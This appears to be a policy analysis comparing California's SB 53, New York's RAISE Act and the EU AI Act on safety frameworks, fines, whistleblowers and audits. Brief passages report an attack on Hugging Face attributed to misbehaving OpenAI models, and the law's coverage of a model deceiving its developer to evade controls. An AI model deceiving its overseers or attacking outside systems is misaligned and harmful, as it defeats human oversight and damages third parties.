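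| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a company publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where they help to deal with the risks |
| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| How can it change the framework? | By publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The same way | By recording what changed and why, and telling the AI Office within five business days |
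| Who enforces the rules? | The attorney general | The Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, it starts January 1, 2027 | Yes, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026 |

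The New York fine in the table comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU fine is for breaking the AI Act, so the Commission could not fine a company just for departing from the code.

A company with €20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. The largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53 would equal less than two and a half hours of sales for a new model that earned $10 million a day. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more. But a manager who looked only at the fine would have little reason to delay a release by even a day. The cost of an investigation and the bad publicity are probably stronger deterrents.

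The European system gives the regulator more information than California's does, but it gives the public less. A company such as Mistral, which signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026, could satisfy the AI Office with a document that outsiders never see. Under California's system, anyone can read a company's framework, except for passages the company removes to protect things like trade secrets or cybersecurity. The company has to explain the removals and keep the full text for five years.

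### Does the law reward vague plans?

According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Suppose one company promises 500 hours of outside testing before each release and completes 450, while another promises "appropriate" testing and completes 50. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though its model is less well tested. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to use the second's vaguer wording.

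Larger fines alone would not stop companies from making vague safety promises, and could encourage them to. If a careful company has a 10% chance of missing a precise target and paying a $1 million fine, promising to meet that target costs it $100,000 on average. With a $600 million fine, the same promise would cost $60 million. High fines therefore work better when the law also sets a minimum level of detail, as the EU code does to some extent.

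California's ten required topics limit vagueness somewhat. A framework that said nothing about how the company identifies dangerous models would not comply, but one with a single vague paragraph on the subject might. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. It defends letting companies design their own practices while the government checks their claims, because the companies have much of the expertise and regulators could easily lock in bad rules. SB 53 does not clearly give any agency the power to demand more detail, so the legislature may have to act.

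The main protection against a company quietly weakening its safety plan is that it must publish a justification for any material change. Critics can then compare the old and new wording, as they did with Google's and Meta's frameworks. The law makes it harder for a company to let a promise lapse, but easier to drop one deliberately.

However, the justification doesn't have to be a good one, and a company could loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The report that accompanies the model might reveal the change, because it must summarize the steps the company took under its framework. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about compliance, so a company that gave a false reason for a change would be taking a legal risk.

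Employees may be the best source of evidence about breaches that outsiders can't see. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law. Large companies must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response. These rules help more when a company's safety framework is precise, because an employee has to be able to tell that the company has broken it.

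SB 53 requires companies to send the state a summary of their risk assessments for internal models every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they choose. A company that picked a yearly schedule could go through several generations of models between summaries, and the state would have to argue that a year was unreasonable.

### The first disputes

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against a misbehaving model that OpenAI's framework required. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI maintained that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long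 periods, and said that indirect tests and its internal safety group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. Under SB 53, OpenAI could easily have done so by publishing a revised rule with an explanation, which would have left little to dispute.

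If the case reached court, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework. An honest mistake about its wording might not be a complete defense, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no official finding appears to have become public since.

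A different weakness is that SB 53's definition of a critical incident usually excludes near misses. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the July attack on Hugging Face met the law's threshold for a mandatory incident report. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Norway's regulator, by contrast, counts near misses on oil platforms because there are too few disasters to learn from.

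State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that the veto was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request helps the case for an amendment, but it doesn't bind OpenAI to anything in the meantime.

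Officials have also used other powers. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirms that the department is formally investigating the attack and has demanded information from OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about its models' misbehavior, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Alabama issued its own subpoena under an ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state asked who had raised safety concerns. The names could lead investigators to important witnesses, but employees who expect to be named may be less willing to write their concerns down.

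### A board seat with a deadline

California's attorney general has a separate agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its plan to reorganize, so it signed a memorandum that left its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new for-profit company. The nonprofit's safety committee kept the power to stop the release of a model. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board.

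OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to that position on September 9, 2026, six or seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The critics also suspect that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI met the condition within the year allowed.

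The appointment was easy to check because anyone can compare two lists of directors. The memorandum's requirement that the safety committee have adequate staff and resources is much harder to verify. Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee a company of OpenAI's size, but without an agreed headcount or budget, they can't point to a clear breach. The attorney general could ask for those figures and publish them.

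### Lawmakers postpone things too

The EU has delayed some of the AI Act's most important rules. Lawmakers moved the start date for its requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts, they moved it from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The duties of companies that make general-purpose models did not change.

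A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready, so many would have had to guess. The European Commission first proposed starting the rules once the standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which makes another delay easier to see. Employers can keep using the software in the meantime, with little protection against its risks beyond existing privacy and discrimination laws.

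The US Congress has yet to pass a comparable national law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House by September 17. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national law could remove the duty to follow a framework.

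### Who should do the checking?

Several proposals in the autumn of 2026 would have outsiders test models or audit companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Elon Musk proposed that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

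An industry body could hire specialists and update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. It could also give every company the same test, which would reduce the advantage of writing a vague plan. But the stockbrokers' regulator answers to a government agency, and it has power because brokers generally have to join it to do business with the public and it can expel them. A voluntary AI body would lack that power, and would rely on money and access from the companies it judged. Musk's version has a different conflict of interest. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also benefit from delaying a competitor or learning its secrets.

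Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, supports outside testing but told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants common measurements, a way to tell the right people about failed tests, and a duty to fix what testers find. Without that duty, a company could add the problems an audit documents to its backlog and leave them unfixed.

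The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest developers. Its sponsors argue in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that one national standard would be clearer than differing state laws. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Companies would not have to write a different report for each state, but states could not set stricter rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

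The White House has chosen a voluntary approach for now. At the end of September, six companies signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment had few details at first. On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The dates make the commitment easier to track, but hiring auditors is only a first step, and they may start work before there are standards to audit against.

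Auditors also need employees who are free to talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside auditors.
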